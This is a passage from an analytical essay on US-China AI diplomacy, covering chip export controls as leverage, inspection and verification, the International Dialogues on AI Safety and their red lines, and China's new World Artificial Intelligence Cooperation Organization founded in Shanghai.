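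Moonshot rents Nvidia chips abroad, so it clearly wants them. Control over access to chips therefore gives Washington more leverage over Chinese companies than over their government, but only the government can sign an agreement. That leverage will also shrink as Chinese factories make more and better chips. If Washington wants to trade access to chips for safety commitments, it will probably get more in return now than in three years.

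The damage to goodwill shows in Chinese public statements but is hard to measure. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Yet Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen despite the new chip rules. Controls have so far been compatible with talks and an incident channel, but nobody has tested whether they would allow anything that requires more trust.

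Controls also make verification easier in some ways and harder in others. They keep the number of Chinese chips small, so inspectors have fewer to count and the United States has more time to respond to cheating. But they also push China to make its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to trace than TSMC's. A licence that let Chinese data centres buy chips in return for accepting inspectors would avoid this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly suggests using access to chips to persuade countries to join an international inspection agency. However, it expects the members to be US allies and not China, so the agency could not inspect the Chinese developers who are now six months behind.

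### Unofficial talks and the Shanghai organisation

Scientists have gone further than their governments in describing what an agreement should forbid. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A later meeting in Venice called for research on verification.

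Neither government has adopted these red lines. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 now discusses some of the same dangers, but Chinese officials could have learned of them in other ways. Meetings between scientists influenced arms control during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American physicists used them to argue to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and this idea later became a basis for the ABM Treaty. That process took years, and AI is changing faster than missiles did.

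Other unofficial contacts involve people closer to power. The Townhall columnist met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and national security strategists. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Such people can discuss an idea without committing their governments to it, which is useful when each side doubts the other's motives.

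China has meanwhile created a wider forum. Xi's government proposed a world body for AI in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members, but not the United States. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

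WAICO's stated aims are broad, from making AI safe to spreading its benefits, and Xinhua's two reports mention no power to inspect anything. The US government opposes global regulation of AI and is unlikely to accept rules from an organisation based in Shanghai. But an agreement between the United States and China would need help from countries that host data centres for both. Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, is one of the five countries where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. If WAICO's members agreed to declare their large data centres, inspectors would have fewer places to search.
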